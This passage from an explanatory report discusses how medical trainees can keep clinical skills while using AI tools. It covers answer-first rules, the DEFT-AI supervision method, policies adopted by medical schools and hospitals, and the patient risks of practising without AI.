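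Waiting to use AI also has drawbacks for trainees. Raka and colleagues cite a study of five academic health centres in which residents who used AI scribes saved 94 minutes in the health record for every eight hours of scheduled work, compared with 13 minutes for clinicians overall. Some trainees will be tempted to use a chatbot on their own phones. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite a survey in which 85.5 percent of medical trainees used AI tools and 97.1 percent had received no formal teaching about them.

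A complete ban would also prevent the transition cohort from learning how AI fails. To avoid this, Queen's lets first-year trainees review AI-written examples with a supervisor. Its policy cites an estimate that 93 percent of AI scribe summaries contain errors, mostly omissions.

Tsim and colleagues object to any rule that treats a whole year group alike. They want learners to decide for each task whether AI should do it, help with it or not be used. In their "Non-Negotiable" category, trainees learn from human experts, because the task needs human judgement or because they would learn too little if AI did it. This makes sense in principle, but it relies on learners to judge their own ability. The paper cites a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95 percent overestimated their performance on simulated patients, so supervisors would probably have to do much of the sorting.

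### Committing to an answer first

An answer-first rule lets trainees use AI on every case, but only after writing down their own diagnosis. The writing experiment described earlier supports this order, because people who committed to a position first reasoned no worse afterwards.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested how answering before seeing the AI's analysis affects doctors' accuracy and time. They gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with the doctor's. Doctors who answered first scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 percent afterwards. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. The 3-point difference between 82 and 85 percent could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and answering first took about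 a minute longer per case.

However, doctors who saw the AI's advice first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. These parts of the answer affect the patient most, so the rule may make care worse. The trial measured the main drawback of answering first but not the main benefits, because it did not test what the doctors could do later without AI, and the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice.

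The doctor's answer also appeared to influence the AI in the trial, even though the system's instructions called for an independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3 percent of the time when the AI had gone first. A trainee could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. To prevent that, the software should complete its analysis before it receives the trainee's answer, and show the analysis only after the trainee has answered.

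### Supervising with DEFT-AI

Trainees will often consult AI before anyone can stop them. In *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin propose that supervisors respond with DEFT-AI, where DEFT stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from the American allergy academy (AAAAI), summarises the steps.

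Suppose a trainee presents a patient with chest pain and a chatbot's list of diagnoses. The supervisor first asks the trainee to reason aloud and to say which tool they used and what they typed into it. The supervisor then asks which findings support or count against each diagnosis, and how the trainee checked the AI's answer. Next, the trainee reflects on what they missed and how well they used the tool. Finally, the supervisor teaches whatever was lacking, which may be about chest pain or about AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for doctors who teach, adds a useful question for the feedback step: where did the trainee and the AI disagree, and which was right?

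Abdulnour and colleagues also suggest that afterwards the trainee should divide the work with the AI on risky or uncertain tasks and keep the critical decisions. They say the trainee can work with the AI throughout on routine, low-risk tasks.

A supervisor can use the method on the next ward round without new software. It also rightly targets silent errors. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. But their article is a review that proposes the method without testing it. The conversation also happens after the AI has answered, so the trainee can no longer attempt that case unaided. Supervisors can make up for this by sometimes asking trainees to work through a case without AI.

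### Who will teach the AI-trained cohort?

DEFT-AI works only if the supervisor can tell whether the trainee or the AI was right. Today's supervisors mostly learned medicine without AI. A doctor who finished training at 33 in 2022 will turn 65 in 2054, so for decades hospitals will still have doctors who trained without AI. But hospitals could lose the ability to teach a particular skill much sooner, as happened with breech birth.

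For a skill that passes the test, the profession therefore needs a plan for replacing the people who teach it. If a country needs 100 teachers of a skill, and each teaches for 20 years, it has to train five new ones every year. The teachers also need enough cases to stay good at the skill, which may mean sending the work done without AI to a few centres. Those centres could keep a library of cases with outcomes that don't depend on AI, and record experts explaining how they read them. Trainees can't ask a recording questions, so recordings can only supplement teachers.

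No study has tested such a plan, and it need not be permanent. Mori and colleagues accept that people may debate whether doctors still need to be involved when a system robustly outperforms them. A professional body could review the question every few years, using actual failure rates, before the last doctors who can teach these skills retire.

### Which measures had hospitals adopted by late 2026?

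The adopted rules mostly concern what trainees may do with AI. Besides the three residency policies in the table, the University of Toronto reports cautious, phased policies at several other Canadian universities, including McGill and McMaster. For medical students, George Washington University's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the MD Program* make teachers responsible for saying when AI use is allowed. OHSU also requires trainees to tell colleagues when AI produced a list of diagnoses they present, which gives supervisors a clear occasion to use DEFT-AI.

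Hospitals have begun to act too. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that the American hospital group Banner Health closely reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

The European curriculum has a weaker status. It is the society's official position, but under its own terms the recommendations "are not rules". DEFT-AI is a teaching method that supervisors can choose to use. It has spread quickly. The allergy academy and Ochsner teach it, and the University of California, San Francisco offers it as a course called *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*.

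Regular "AI-off" exercises, in which trainees write a full note without AI help, are still a proposal from Raka and colleagues. In May 2026 they checked public information from 25 leading US medical schools and found that two had made AI part of the core curriculum and two were running pilots. None of the courses they found covered AI scribes.

OHSU's policy requires trainees to acquire skills both with AI and without it, but neither it nor the two Canadian policies specifies how many cases trainees must do unaided. None of the three requires qualified doctors to show that they can still work without AI, so the adopted rules protect the transition cohort's skills better than those of the doctors who are supposed to supervise it.

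### Does practising without AI harm patients today?

The main objection to these measures is that they withhold a useful tool from patients so that a doctor can learn. How much harm this does depends on the doctor's experience. In the trial by Pedersen and colleagues, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate was nearly 8 percentage points higher with the software, while the experienced doctors gained nothing from it. If the software caused that difference, an inexperienced doctor who did 50 colonoscopies without it would miss polyps of 5 millimetres or more in about four extra patients.

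Experienced doctors can therefore probably practise without AI at little risk to their patients. Trainees need the practice more, but their patients face a higher risk. The average risk is uncertain. Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in everyday practice in which detection software brought no improvement, although it did in the randomised study of American veterans' hospitals.

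Doctors can do much of this practice without giving up the AI's help, by answering before they see its analysis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis improved about two thirds as much as those who saw it at the start. This is a form of double reading, in which two readers examine the same case separately. It suits scans, heart tracings and laboratory slides, because the patient still gets the AI's reading before anyone acts. In an emergency, the AI's alert can go straight to a supervisor while the trainee works out an answer.

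Practising on old cases carries no risk for patients, and a trainee can see dozens of rare heart tracings in an afternoon and learn at once what each patient had. Trainees can't learn to take a history or handle an instrument this way. Old cases also make rare diseases look common, and people are better at finding things they expect to see.

Simulation can cover more of the job. Raka and colleagues propose that trainees hold consultations with actors or mannequins, then correct an AI-written note containing planted errors. The trainees also estimate how many errors they caught and compare this with the true number. This measures the rescue rate for silent errors, which a test with the AI switched off can't do. A hospital could also rehearse an outage that takes down patient records as well as the AI, much as pilots rehearse emergencies. But simulation needs staff and equipment, and some hospitals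 have little of either.

Practice on live patients without AI is easiest to justify when handling the patient or the instrument is part of the skill, and when the trainee has already done well on recorded cases. In colonoscopy, a hospital might avoid most of the risk by showing the boxes that the software draws around suspected growths on a second screen that only the supervisor can see. The trainee would search unaided, and the supervisor would speak up if the trainee was about to move the camera past a growth.
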